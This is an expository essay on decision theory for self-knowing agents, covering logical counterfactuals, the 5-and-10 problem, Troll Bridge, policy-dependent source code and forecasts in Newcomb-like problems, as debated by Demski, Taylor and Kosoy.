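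Some philosophers, including Alan Hájek, treat conditional probability as basic rather than defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Demski claimed that an agent who does this can be immune to both the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge. Such an agent may be certain that it will take the $5 bill and still expect to get $10 if it takes the other one. It then takes the $10 bill, and the argument that would use Löb's theorem does not arise.

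He developed the idea in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021). He argued there that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones, because otherwise a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he thought the agent should not *compute* the first from the second. The two should agree in real situations but may differ inside a hypothetical argument. For example, suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing on both measures. Under the hypothesis that it has proved that crossing yields −10, its conditional expectation falls, but its counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent therefore still crosses, the troll has no reason to act, and the bridge stands. A proof that crossing yields −10 would then not imply that it does, so Löb's theorem does not apply, and the two expectations never differ in practice.

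A troll could blow up the bridge for any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski answers that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide evidentially. Evidential agents don't cross either, so no agent could succeed, and failure would no longer show that the agent had made a mistake.

This is a research plan, and Demski says he has not yet constructed a rule that works. Most of the philosophers he draws on drop the ratio only where it would mean dividing by zero, but he needs to block the step from a proof of "if A then B" to certainty of B given A even where A has positive probability. In the version built on conditional bets, which are refunded if the condition turns out false, he thinks the agent most likely still needs the chicken rule. The rule would do less harm there, because the agent could also cross for a good reason.

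Demski was surprised that Taylor's nonrealism combined two ideas that Demski considers separate. One is that many different counterfactual beliefs can be reasonable, subject only to a few rules of coherence, much as with probabilities. The other is that an agent should assess an action by adding the action to what it knows and seeing what follows. In his view, Troll Bridge counts against the second idea but not the first. If he is right, denying that there are facts about what would have happened does not commit one to choosing by material conditionals.

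### Taylor's reasons for leaving the view

Taylor's own first complaint is that the robot cannot judge whether it chose well by using the conditionals that guided its choice. Once the robot knows that its program returns X, every material conditional about taking Y is vacuously true.

Other agents face the same difficulty. An observer with a faster computer may have already known that the robot would take X, so the conditionals about Y were empty for the observer but still informative for the robot. Taylor calls this a sort of relativism and says that it makes "global accounting" difficult, because agents who know different things cannot easily evaluate each other's actions. One commenter replied that the relativism is not serious, since the agent who knows more is more right. But here the agent who knows more has nothing useful to say about Y. It could reconstruct what the robot was able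 to prove at the time and judge whether the robot reasoned well, but not whether Y was the better option.

Her other complaint is that the natural theory for a nonrealist is timeless decision theory, since the agent asks what its action implies given everything it has already observed. The agent therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, which makes it dynamically inconsistent.

### The happy dance problem

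A nonrealist might try to fix this by choosing a policy before any observations come in, and by expressing the policy as a material conditional, such as "if the coin lands tails, I pay". Demski objected with the *happy dance problem*. An agent may receive some money, and if it does, it can either dance for joy or not. It finds dancing embarrassing, which reduces the value of the money by $100. Before it learns whether the money has come, it has these beliefs:

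| | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money, dance | 0.4 | $900 |

Dancing has no effect on whether the money comes, so a policy of dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and a policy of not dancing is worth $500. But suppose the agent evaluates each policy by conditioning on a material conditional:

- "If I get the money, I dance" rules out only the second row. The probability of money becomes 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, and the policy scores $400.
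- "If I get the money, I don't dance" rules out only the third row. The probability of money falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, and the policy scores about $167.

The agent decides to dance. Both conditionals are automatically true when no money comes, so conditioning on either removes only cases in which the agent is rich. Because the agent expects to dance, conditioning on the one that rules out dancing removes most of those cases and makes the money look unlikely.

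Taylor answered that by the time the agent considers whether to dance, it should already have updated on receiving the money. It then compares $900 with $1,000 and doesn't dance. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem. But once the agent knows that it has the money, "if I get the money, I dance" is equivalent to "I dance". The material conditional makes a difference only for an agent that chooses before updating, and it gives that agent the wrong answer. Taylor's reply therefore defends the timeless version of the view, which refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

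### Whether a function already contains counterfactuals

The agent could avoid the wrong answer by conditioning on a statement about its program, such as A(money) = dance, where A(obs) is the action the program returns on observation obs. This statement can be true or false whether or not any money comes. If it is independent of the money, conditioning on it leaves the probability of money at 0.5, and the agent gets the correct values of $450 and $500.

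Demski argued that a nonrealist can't consistently use this solution. He calls a counterfactual *real* if it can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has landed heads. The material conditional "if tails, I pay" is then automatically true, and the probability of paying given tails is undefined. But A(tails) = pay can still be true or false. So describing the agent as a function means accepting that there is a fact about what it would do after an observation it never makes. A strict nonrealist can say only that Omega computes something it labels "what the agent would have done", and that there is no correct way to compute it.

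Taylor first replied that conditioning on A(obs) = act still involves an indicative conditional, not a counterfactual. When Demski pressed the point, Taylor answered that if obs is something the agent perceives, such as a coin, then A(obs) = act is an ordinary logical fact about what a program returns on an input. She was trying to avoid logical counterfactuals, not facts of this kind. She conceded that Demski's point makes sense if the observation is itself a logical fact.

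The distinction lets Taylor say what A does on inputs A never receives. But once an agent has worked out what A does, it still can't compare policies by conditioning, because every policy except its own then has probability zero.

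## Letting the source code depend on the policy

Those probabilities are zero because the agent treats it as settled that A returns X on its observations and that its own program is A. The first fact is a matter of computation, so supposing it false leads to a contradiction. The robot learned the second by looking. In the proposal that Taylor came to prefer in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, the second fact varies. A robot with another policy would have had another program, so the agent is comparing options that belong to robots with different code.

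### From a different action to a different program

Let "A", in quotation marks, stand for the listing of program A, which the robot reads before it chooses. The listing is an input like any other, so every program has some response to it, including programs whose own listing is different. Taylor's argument then has six steps:

1. A program implements exactly one policy.
2. The robot's program is A, and A returns X after reading "A". So the robot's policy prescribes X after reading "A".
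3. A robot that took Y after reading "A" would have a policy that prescribes Y there, which is a different policy.
4. By 1, its program would not be A. Call it B.
5. A robot reads the program it actually has, so this robot would have read "B".
6. It would therefore not have read "A".

The argument starts with a robot that takes Y after reading "A" and ends with a robot that never reads "A". Taylor finds the error behind this in the robot's original question. The robot asked what would have happened if it had learned that its code was A and had then taken Y. It changed its action but kept what it had read, even though changing its policy would also have changed what it read. No robot that reads its code correctly ever reads "A" and takes Y, so the question has no answer, and there is no need to invent an impossible world to supply one.

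The robot can still ask what would have happened if its policy had *prescribed* Y after reading "A". Program B may well have such a policy. But a robot with program B reads "B" and follows its policy's response to "B", which could be X. As Taylor puts it, the action depends directly on that response and indirectly on the entire policy, because the policy determines which program the robot has.

Step 5 can fail because, as one commenter pointed out, something might interfere with what the robot sees, and someone might have a reason to interfere. If a prankster shows "A" to a robot whose program is B, the robot can take Y after reading "A" without contradiction, but it is wrong about its own code. Taylor's argument covers robots that can trust what they read, and the original contradiction arose only for those robots.

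### Observations that depend on later choices

People normally assume that what an agent sees up to a certain time depends only on what it did before that time. Taylor calls this *linear interactive causality* and describes it as the assumption that the agent is in a *partially observable Markov decision process*. In this standard model, the world has a hidden state that the agent's actions change one step at a time, so an action can affect later states and observations but not earlier ones.

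With *o* for observations, *a* for actions and π for the policy, the assumption is that the probability

P(*o*ₜ | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁; π)

is the same for every policy π that could have produced the history so far. Suppose the robot reads its code before it does anything else. It has not acted yet, so under linear interactive causality every policy would have the same chance of reading "A". But a robot can read "A" only if its program is A, so the chance is zero for every policy that A does not implement.

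The source code a robot reads can also depend on what it would do much later. Suppose two robots behave identically for 99 days and differ on the 100th. They have different policies and therefore different programs, so they read different listings on the first morning, before either has done anything. Each robot's program existed before that morning and determines both the listing and what the robot does on day 100, so this requires no signal from the future. But when a robot compares the two policies, it has to treat what it reads on day 1 as depending on what it does on day 100.

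Taylor considers this the main problem with her view, because it makes decisions harder to analyse. Under linear interactive causality, an agent can use *backward induction*, finding the best final action for each possible history, then the best action just before that, and so on back to the start. This works because changing a late action doesn't change earlier observations. With this method, an agent with two actions in each of ten situations has ten separate choices to make. If its late actions can change its early observations, it may have to compare all 1,024 complete policies.

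Taylor suggested studying simpler classes of environment in which such assumptions can be made. She warned against using linear interactive causality to analyse an agent that is learning its own source code, because that brings the contradiction back.

### Updateless about observations, but not about logic

If the reading depends on the policy, the robot cannot assess a different policy while holding its reading fixed. Like an updateless agent, it has to assess policies as if it had not yet read anything. Taylor therefore regards updateless decision theory as the natural theory for this view. Her agent pays in counterfactual mugging even after the coin has landed tails, which removes the dynamic inconsistency she disliked in counterfactual nonrealism.

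The argument about source code shows only that the robot must set aside any observation that a different policy would have changed. The coin would have landed tails whatever the robot's policy, so the robot could consistently hold the coin fixed, vary its program, and refuse to pay. Demski considered a version of the view in which the agent updates on its observations and grants only that it might have had different code if it had acted differently. That seemed fine to him, but he doubted that it solved anything. To justify paying, Taylor also needs the older argument for updateless choice, that agents with a policy of paying do better on average.

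Demski saw a different problem for an agent that is updateless about everything, which sets aside the results of its own calculations as well as its observations. Such an agent has no reason to trust its beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour, because getting those right takes reasoning as well as a good starting guess. Taylor replied that she intended the agent to be updateless about observations but to use the logical facts it works out. Her robot therefore keeps the fact that A returns X after reading "A", but sets aside the fact that its own program is A.

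Martín Soto's draft report "Logically Updateless Decision-Making" (2023), quoted by a commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, explains why the two kinds of fact differ. Omega can run an agent's algorithm on a different observation to find out how the agent would have responded, and this involves no contradiction.

Suppose Omega wants to know how the agent would have responded if some odd digit of pi had been even. Omega can run the algorithm and tell the agent that the digit is even, but the agent may calculate the digit, see that Omega's claim is false, and perhaps conclude that it is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with the part of the agent's computation that calculates the digit. Soto says there is no principled way to identify that part.

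Under Taylor's compromise, the agent is still dynamically inconsistent when the gamble is on a logical fact. Suppose Omega runs the mugging with a digit of pi in place of the coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is even and, if the digit is odd, gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Before the agent works out the digit, paying looks like the better policy. Once it has worked out that the digit is even, it takes that fact as given, sees no chance of the $10,000, and refuses. Demski said he liked this separate treatment of logical and empirical uncertainty because nobody had found a way to treat the two alike, short of updating on everything, but hated it because treating them so differently still felt wrong.

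### The value of a policy

On Taylor's view, the value of a policy is the expected utility of the histories in which the agent's program implements that policy. She did not write this as a formula, but one way to do so is

V(π) = Σ Q(*c* | π) · P(*h* | *c*) · U(*h*),

where the sum runs over all programs *c* and all histories *h*. Q(*c* | π) is the probability that the agent has program *c*, supposing that its policy is π. It is zero unless *c* implements π. P(*h* | *c*) is the probability of a history for an agent with program *c*, and U(*h*) is the value of that history. In every history with a nonzero probability, a robot that reads its own code reads the listing of *c*.

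The formula is a special case of the updateless rule for scoring policies, which takes the probabilities M(*f*, *E*) as given. Taylor said that updateless decision theory makes sense when someone has already divided the problem into an agent and an environment and specified the consequences of each policy. She offered policy-dependent source code as a way to interpret the theory when physics is deterministic and the agent can know the physics. Under this interpretation, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* for an agent whose program implements *f*, averaged over the programs the agent might have.

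### A constructed example: the maker's battery

Suppose a maker builds robots and inspects their programs. She gives a battery worth 100 to each robot whose program will make it take Y after reading its own listing, and she is never wrong about this. Each robot then reads its listing and takes X or Y. Taking X is worth 10 more than taking Y, with or without the battery.

Consider four programs that differ only in how they respond to "A" and to every other listing:

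| Program | After reading "A" | After any other listing | What the robot reads and does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | reads "A", takes X | 10 |
| B | Y | Y | reads "B", takes Y, has the battery | 100 |
| C | Y | X | reads "C", takes X | 10 |
| D | X | Y | reads "D", takes Y, has the battery | 100 |

If each policy has only the program shown, Q is 1 for that program and the last column gives V(π). The policies of B and D are the best.

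Program C shows why the robot has to compare entire policies. Suppose a robot with program A asks what would have happened if its policy had differed only in prescribing Y after reading "A". That policy is C's, but a robot with program C reads "C", takes X and gets no battery, so the change gains nothing. A robot with program D would respond to "A" exactly as A does, but it gets the battery because it reads "D" and takes Y.

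Now compare the actions with the code held fixed:

| | Program is A, no battery | Program is B, battery |
|---|---|---|
| Take X | 10 | 110 |
| Take Y | 0 | 100 |

Taking X is now better by 10 in both columns. Backward induction also favors X, because it compares the actions after the robot has read a listing. A robot that takes X after every listing has A's policy, which is worth 10. But the payoffs 0 and 110 come from logical counterfactuals. No robot ever receives them, because program A never takes Y after reading "A" and program B never takes X.

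Comparing programs is useful even though the robot cannot swap its program for a better one, because a program can make the comparison itself. Let E be a program that calculates the values in the first table and does what the best policy prescribes for the listing it has read. After reading "E", it finds B's and D's policies tied at 100, and both prescribe Y. So E takes Y, and because the maker foresaw this, E's robot has the battery. A program that holds its code fixed takes X, and its robot has no battery.

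A causal decision theorist will object, as in Newcomb's problem, that E's robot gave up 10 when it already had the battery. The disagreement exists only because the maker rewards programs. If she handed out no batteries, taking X would be worth 10 and taking Y 0 on either method, so everyone would take X.

### Why a proof about A does no harm

Suppose a robot with program A proves that A returns X after reading "A". If it also holds fixed that its program is A, it can conclude that it will not take a different action, Y. Spurious counterfactuals about Y may then mislead it, as they misled the agent in the 5-and-10 problem.

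A robot that uses policy-dependent source code can find the same proof and still assess Y correctly. To score the policy of always taking Y, it supposes that its program implements that policy, so its program is B rather than A. The proof about A is still valid, but the robot could conclude "I will take X" from it only by adding that its own program is A, which contradicts the supposition. It works out what happens to a robot with program B and gets 100.

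Taylor concludes that such an agent does not need the chicken rule, which prevents an agent from proving what it would not do. The agent can know exactly what A does, because the comparison relies on ordinary facts about what several programs do, and learning one of these facts does not make any other vacuous.

Letting the source code depend on the policy also answers Taylor's complaint about global accounting. In the battery example, the robot and an observer with a faster computer both assign 10 to A's policy and 100 to B's, before and after the choice, but they need to agree on which program goes with each policy.

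Demski had asked whether exploration and Troll Bridge would still cause problems, and Taylor answered that some might remain. She thought the exploration problem depended on whether the agent had a good model of the world, which is hard to learn on any approach. Whether the agent crosses the bridge depends on how it picks the alternative program. She considered many ways of picking it "stupid", such as inserting a special case into the existing code, and the troll could punish them.

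Taylor said in the same discussion that policy-dependent source code was by no means well worked out, but she claimed it was more likely to succeed than a theory of logical counterfactuals, which has to overcome a contradiction at the outset. She has since said that the approach works less well than she thought when she wrote the post. It also still lacks a rule for Q. The argument shows that a robot with a different policy would not have had program A, but not which program it would have had instead.

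## Which other program would the agent have had?

Suppose a robot with program A takes a $5 bill and wonders what would have happened if it had taken the $10 bill instead. If source code depends on policy, the robot would have had a different program. But countless programs take the $10 bill, and one commenter on Taylor's post argued that this brings back the problem of global accounting. Two observers who imagine different replacements for A may disagree about whether the robot chose well, even if both know exactly what every program does.

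Taylor agreed that her argument does not determine which other program the agent would have had. She said that this doesn't matter in most decision problems, and that in some others one can assume a family of programs, but that theoretical problems remain.

Which program the agent would have had doesn't matter with the two bills, because any program that takes the $10 bill gets $10, or in the battery example, because every program that always takes Y is worth 100. It would matter if she gave the battery only to robots that take Y *and* have programs of fewer than 1,000 lines. Always taking Y would then be worth 100 with a short program and 0 with a long one. If *q* is the probability that the program would have been short, the policy is worth 100*q*, and the robot should prefer X, which is worth 10, whenever *q* is below 10%. To find *q*, the robot needs the distribution Q(*c* | π) over the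 programs that implement the policy.

### The smallest edit

The commenter who proposed A′, a copy of A with one exception added, took the idea from Pearl's *twin networks*. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) credits the method to Alexander Balke and Pearl and uses the example of a sprinkler. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, and either of them makes the ground slippery. You see that the sprinkler is on and the ground is slippery, and you want to know whether the ground would have been slippery with the sprinkler off.

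1. Write down the model twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened.
2. Let both copies share the background factors, such as the season and the chance events behind the weather.
3. Enter the observations in the first copy: sprinkler on, ground slippery.
4. In the second copy only, replace the rule for the sprinkler with "off".
5. Calculate how likely slippery ground is in the second copy.

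"On" and "off" describe different copies, so they don't contradict each other. The observations still matter because what we learn from them about the season also applies to the second copy and changes the probability of rain there.

The same construction works on programs. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes an automatic version, which is valid as long as no variable in the program depends on itself. The commenter had also worked on an early version of *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021), which presents a programming language for counterfactual questions. The language is called Omega but is unrelated to the predictor. With it, one can ask for the probability that a medicine that failed at one dose would have worked at twice that dose.

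For the robot, the two copies are the same, including the programmers, until it receives its program. In the second copy, it receives A′ instead of A. The robot then reads "A′", anyone who inspects it finds A′, and later events follow from that change.

The exception in A′ has to test for something that will still be true when the robot runs A′, such as the date. If A′ is A plus the line "after reading 'A', take Y", it behaves like program C in the battery example, and the exception never applies.

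It is also unclear whether "smallest" refers to the change in the code or the change in behaviour. Suppose A contains a line that picks the option with the maximum payoff. Changing "max" to "min" alters only two letters and makes the robot take the other bill, but it also makes the robot choose badly everywhere else. Adding an exception for this one choice takes a new line of code but leaves the rest of the robot's behaviour unchanged. The commenter evidently wanted the smallest change in behaviour.

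In the supposed world, the programmers still set out to write A, but the robot has A′. This is consistent, since somebody could have made a copying error, but it means the robot can't infer anything about its programmers from its policy. If Omega predicts the robot's choice by reading its code, the robot still takes one box. If Omega only interviewed the programmers, its prediction is the same whether the robot has A or A′. The robot then takes both boxes, and finds that Omega predicted this from the interviews.

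Taylor worried that a problem like Troll Bridge could punish special cases. Suppose an inspector reads each robot's program and fines the robot $50 if it contains an exception for today's choice of bills. A robot that has concluded it will take the $5 bill assigns $5 to that option. It assesses the $10 bill by imagining A′, whose exception would incur the fine, and gets −$40, so it takes the $5 bill. If it had concluded that it would take the $10 bill, taking the $5 bill would have required the exception, and it would have taken the $10 bill. The inspector doesn't fine the robot in either case, but in the first case the threat of a fine keeps it from taking the better bill. As in the original 5-and-10 problem, the expectation is self-fulfilling, but here the conditional about the $10 bill is not vacuous, because a robot with program A′ would pay the fine.

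### The most probable program

The robot could instead ask which program it would most likely have had if it were going to take the other bill. It then has to consider why its programmers would have written that program, which means imagining a different past. Balke and Pearl (1994) pointed out in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but give different answers about what would have happened. The robot knows its own mechanism, A, in full, but it also needs to know the mechanism that produced A, and that information is hard to get.

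Demski thought this approach would involve radical changes to the universe. In his example, an agent repeatedly faces the 5-and-10 problem. The left path always gives 10 and the right path gives 5, and experience has taught the agent to go left. To consider going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that has had the same experience and goes right anyway.

Such an agent might come from a world where repeated 5-and-10 problems hardly ever occur, so that a program that handles them badly does little harm. But Demski suggested that in that world the right path probably doesn't pay 5. It might well pay 100. If the agent assigns probability *r* to a payoff of 100 and otherwise expects 5, going right is worth 5 + 95*r*. This exceeds 10 when *r* is above about 5.3%, so the agent goes right, although in the real world it gets 5.

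Taylor agreed that this was a problem but asked whether logical counterfactuals have the same problem, since it is also strange to suppose that a known program for choosing the best option returns "right" when left is obviously best. She argued that an agent that intends to go right on the 100th turn should expect to find that its code is not a pure optimizer.

Demski felt that she had missed his point. The most plausible world in which the agent is not a pure optimizer may be very different from the real one, and whether that world is better or worse matters little when choosing a path.

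### Exception selves

To make the danger concrete, Demski imagined a series of "exception selves". Number N has a built-in rule: once at least N turns have passed, go right if you have gone right at most 1/N of the time. He then supposed that the worlds that produce such selves are "a bit wild", with payoffs that vary a great deal, and that a tenth of them are much richer than anything the agent could achieve in reality. Among ten such worlds one would expect one rich one, so by about N = 10 there should be an exception self in a very attractive world. (If the worlds are independent, the chance of at least one rich world among the first ten is about 65%.)

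Suppose number 10 is the lucky one. The real agent goes left ten times. On turn 11 the lucky self would go right, so if the agent went left again, it would have to conclude that it was somebody else, in a poorer world. It therefore goes right. That makes one right turn in 11, still less than a tenth, so it goes right again on turn 12. It then goes left through turn 20, when exactly a tenth of its turns have been right, and goes right on turns 21, 31, 41 and so on.

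In the long run the agent averages 9.5 per turn instead of 10, in a problem where it should easily learn to go left every time. As Demski put it, the agent copies a lucky agent because doing anything else would prove that it was unlucky.

He called this outcome "far from obvious" because he was playing "fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason. The wild worlds and the figure of a tenth are suppositions. Much also depends on Q. If the agent considers only the most probable world for each exception, then the more exceptions it considers, the more likely it is to find one whose world is rich. If it averages over all the worlds that might have produced a given exception, the rich and poor ones may cancel out, though this isn't guaranteed.

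Disappointing payoffs may not correct the agent's mistake either. Once an agent that updates on its observations goes right and gets 5, it can discard any world in which the right path pays 100. But an updateless agent keeps such worlds in its calculation, and a policy of going right still makes them more probable.

### What an agent would be if it went right

Taylor answered by distinguishing two meanings of "utility function". John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles are coherent acts as if maximizing the expected value of some function. In this sense, the utility function summarizes the agent's behaviour, and a different policy may have a different one. But an agent still deciding what to do works with a preliminary idea of its utility function, U, which its eventual behaviour may not match.

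Suppose U is higher the more often the agent goes left, and the agent considers a policy of going right on the 10th turn. Taylor saw three possibilities:

- Going right on that turn maximizes U.
- The agent maximizes some function other than U.
- The agent does not maximize anything.

A logical counterfactual requires the first possibility, since it keeps the program for maximizing U but changes its output. Taylor considered this the strangest of the three. It is hard to see how going right could maximize U, but easy to imagine an agent that wants something else or has a quirk in its code.

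This is a good reply to anyone who prefers logical counterfactuals because they leave the world looking normal. It doesn't resolve Demski's doubt about whether the payoffs in the other worlds are relevant to the agent's choice. Taylor acknowledged that those worlds could be "weird in a problematic way". A utility function with many exceptions is complicated, and agents with complicated utility functions probably come from a different process than agents with simple ones. Each odd decision is then further evidence that the agent has an unusual origin, and Demski's example depends on this link between going right and living in an unusual world.

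### The smoking lesion

Taylor noticed that the situation resembled a much older puzzle, the *smoking lesion*, which Wolfgang Schwarz discusses in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. In the puzzle, smoking and lung cancer are strongly correlated only because a lesion causes both the cancer and the tendency to smoke. Should someone who enjoys smoking give it up?

Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer is worth −1,000. Suppose also that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer. An evidential agent who applies these rates to itself gets 10 − 200 = −190 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so it abstains. A causal agent reasons that smoking doesn't change whether it has the lesion, so smoking is better by 10 either way.

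The parallel with exception selves goes like this:

| | Smoking lesion | Repeated 5-and-10 problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | the lesion | an unusual process that made the agent |
| Choice it makes likelier | smoking | going right |
| Other effect | cancer | a rich world |

In both cases the choice is evidence about the hidden cause but does not produce that cause's other effect. Demski's agent gives up 5 because going right would be good news, just as the evidential agent gives up the harmless pleasure of smoking because it would be bad news. Taylor expected policy-dependent source code to share a lot with evidential decision theory, since both treat "what sort of agent I am" as a consequence of one's policy.

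Many evidential decision theorists deny that their theory forbids smoking. According to the *tickle defence*, the lesion influences the choice through an urge to smoke, which the agent can feel. Once the agent has taken the urge into account, its choice provides no further evidence about the lesion. Taylor's robot can't use its knowledge of its own code in the same way to stop its choice from being evidence about its origin, because it sets aside what it has read when it compares policies. Otherwise it would seem to be in an even better position than an agent that feels an urge, since it knows the program that will make the choice.

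The robot could break the link between its policy and its program's origin by assuming that a different policy would mean only the smallest edit to its program, with the same programmers. Exception selves in rich worlds would then no longer appeal to it, but it would do badly against an Omega who had interviewed its programmers. The robot can do well against that Omega only if it treats its policy as evidence about where its program came from, and the same inference makes the exception selves appealing.

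Taylor thought analysing the smoking lesion again would help, but wasn't sure she had the right concepts yet. Demski said her points made sense and that he found the approach more plausible than on first reading. He still expected it to fail because of the problem he had sketched.

### What Demski and Taylor thought later

By 2021 Demski was more optimistic about counterfactuals in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted him in a newsletter (MIRI 2021) as saying that he had considered the problem "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from some mathematics. It also noted that Alex Mennen had since criticized one of his core arguments.

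Demski returned to the smoking lesion in *Coherent Care* (2026). If causal agents smoke, and know that they do, they can't believe both that the statistics are true and that they apply to them. So nobody can consistently put a causal agent into the problem as described. Demski had set the puzzle aside for years for this reason, until he noticed something similar in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent with the right policy never sees the empty box that the problem describes. Yet that problem seemed perfectly well defined to him.

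He therefore proposed defining a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns, perhaps with some randomness, a world and a utility. The function may depend on what the procedure would do in any number of situations, but not on the procedure's source code. He calls a problem *calibrated* for an agent when the agent's expectations match what happens once its procedure is in place. The smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for a causal agent.

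Under this definition, two programs that implement the same policy always get the same score, so it no longer matters which of them the agent would have had. The definition rules out an inspector who fines exceptions, because fining a program for how it is written requires reading it. Exception selves also lose their appeal. Someone who uses a procedure for going right in the repeated 5-and-10 problem gets 5 per turn, because changing the procedure doesn't change the problem.

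But these advantages depend on standing outside the problem and replacing one procedure with another. Demski acknowledges that someone who finds an agent already at work in the world can't ask how other procedures would have done. He also accepts that real agents can be badly wrong about their circumstances, and thinks that calibration should be replaced only by a more realistic theory of how agents learn.

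Taylor later took a different approach, modelling the 5-and-10 problem in *linear logic*, where using a premise can use it up. In this logic, a dollar can buy a candy bar or a piece of gum, but not both. Her agent likewise starts with a single token that it can exchange for either $5 or $10. It may conclude that its program returned the matching answer only after the exchange. Until then it can't use its source code to rule out either bill, so it can compare the two without imagining another program. Taylor handled spurious counterfactuals in essentially the way already known for proof-based agents.

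The exercise made her worry less about global accounting and more about policy-dependent source code, which needs an ensemble of deterministic universes. In a single deterministic universe the robot has only program A, so there are no other programs for Q to assign probabilities to. She moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism but was still not confident in it.

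## Learning one's source code and learning a forecast of one's action

Taylor's proposal requires the robot to imagine that it had a different program, and nobody has found a general rule for which program that would be. Imagining a different forecast is easier, and anyone who works through Newcomb's problem does so when comparing the case where Omega forecast that the agent would take one box with the case where it forecast two. In the discussion of *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Kosoy suggested that imagining a different program is nearly the same as imagining a different forecast.

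She wrote that the source code in Taylor's thought experiment is "more or less equivalent" to Omega in problems like Newcomb's. The kind of learning agent she had in mind could reason about arbitrary programs and discover that one of them predicts the agent's own actions. Taylor restated this as a similarity between discovering "my source code is A" and discovering "Omega predicts my action is equal to A()", where A() is whatever A returns, and expected both discoveries to lead to similar results. Policy-dependent source code would then correspond to an Omega whose forecast depends on the policy the agent intends to follow. To compare policies, the agent has to imagine different forecasts, just as Taylor's robot has to imagine reading different code.

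Kosoy guardedly agreed with this last step. In her own theory, which she called quasi-Bayesianism, an agent scores each policy by the worst environment its beliefs allow, and that environment depends on the policy. "I guess that in this sense it is analogous," she wrote.

### Four ways to respond to a forecast

Neither of them worked out the comparison in detail, but a small constructed example is enough to test it. Suppose Omega tells the agent its forecast, "X" or "Y", and the agent then takes X or Y. The agent has four policies to choose from:

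| Policy | After hearing "X" | After hearing "Y" | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | X | X | only "X" |
| Always Y | Y | Y | only "Y" |
| Obey | X | Y | either |
| Defy | Y | X | neither |

If the agent always takes X or always takes Y, a perfect Omega can announce only one forecast. If the agent obeys the forecast, Omega can announce either action and be right. If the agent defies the forecast by doing the opposite, Omega has no true forecast to announce. Kosoy made the same point on the podcast AXRP, saying that nobody can tell you what you are going to do because you might listen and then do the opposite.

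This problem affects a larger share of policies as the number of actions grows. With *n* actions and *n* possible forecasts, (*n* − 1)ⁿ of the *n*ⁿ policies make every forecast false. That share is 1/4 for two actions and 8/27 for three, and it rises towards about 37%.

In the transparent form of Newcomb's problem, the defiant agent takes both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty. If Omega filled box B exactly when it predicted that the agent would take one box, either prediction would be wrong for this agent. Drescher's version avoids this difficulty because Omega predicts only what the agent would do *upon seeing both boxes full*, which every policy specifies, whatever the agent ends up seeing.

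Suppose the maker in the battery example tells each robot her forecast instead of letting it read its code. The forecast can then play the same role as the code. Say she gives a robot the battery, worth 100, and the forecast "Y". Taking X is still worth 10 more than taking Y, so a robot that holds the forecast fixed compares 110 with 100 and takes X. If it reasons the same way after hearing "X", it always takes X, so a maker who predicts perfectly would have told it "X", and it ends up with 10. A robot that lets the forecast vary with its policy assigns 10 to always taking X and 100 to always taking Y, the same values that Taylor's robot gets by letting its code vary. A robot that does whatever the forecast says gets 10 or 100, depending on which forecast the maker picks, and Kosoy's decision rule would use the lower figure.

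### Why no program can defy its own listing

In principle, a robot that reads a program listing has the same four policies available. It could always take X, always take Y, do what the listed program does when it reads its own listing, or do the opposite. If the listed program halts after reading its own listing, it takes either X or Y, and its listing is called an X-listing or a Y-listing accordingly.

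A program that always takes X has an X-listing, and one that always takes Y has a Y-listing. An obedient program can have either, because its author can add a line that sets how it responds to its own listing, and either response counts as obeying. This matches the first three rows of the table.

Now suppose that a deterministic program N defies every such listing, and that it halts when it reads its own.

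1. After reading an X-listing, N takes Y. After reading a Y-listing, it takes X.
2. N halts after reading "N", so it takes either X or Y.
3. If it takes X, then "N" is an X-listing, and by step 1 N takes Y after reading it.
4. If it takes Y, then "N" is a Y-listing, and by step 1 N takes X after reading it.
5. Either way, N returns two different actions on the same input, which is impossible.

This is a *diagonal argument*, which derives a contradiction by applying a procedure to a description of itself. Someone could still try to write N as a program that runs the listed program on that program's own listing, waits for the answer and returns the other action. This works for any other program that halts on its own listing. But given "N", it starts a second copy of N on "N", which starts a third, and none of them returns an action. On AXRP, Kosoy mentioned an infinite loop of this kind as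 a reason an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself.

A program can still have access to its complete source code. The lecture notes *Self reference* describe a program that starts by obtaining its own description, so nobody has to supply it. The robot can read its code and reason about it without contradiction, as long as it doesn't try to do anything other than what the code returns.

The defiant policy therefore fails in both versions, but for different reasons. No robot can defy its own source code, so a robot comparing policies can leave the defiant policy out. An agent can defy a forecast with only two lines of code, which forces Omega to make a mistake, keep quiet or refuse to play. An agent facing a supposedly perfect Omega therefore needs some way to score a policy that it could easily follow but for which Omega could never announce a correct forecast.

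### Errors and scope

A forecast can be wrong, so an agent that hears "X" from an Omega with 99% accuracy can suppose that it takes Y without contradicting anything it knows. If a robot knows its program is A and has worked out that A returns X, supposing that it takes Y contradicts what it knows. It may worry about faulty hardware or a false listing, but then it doubts whether its behaviour comes from A, while still knowing that A returns X.

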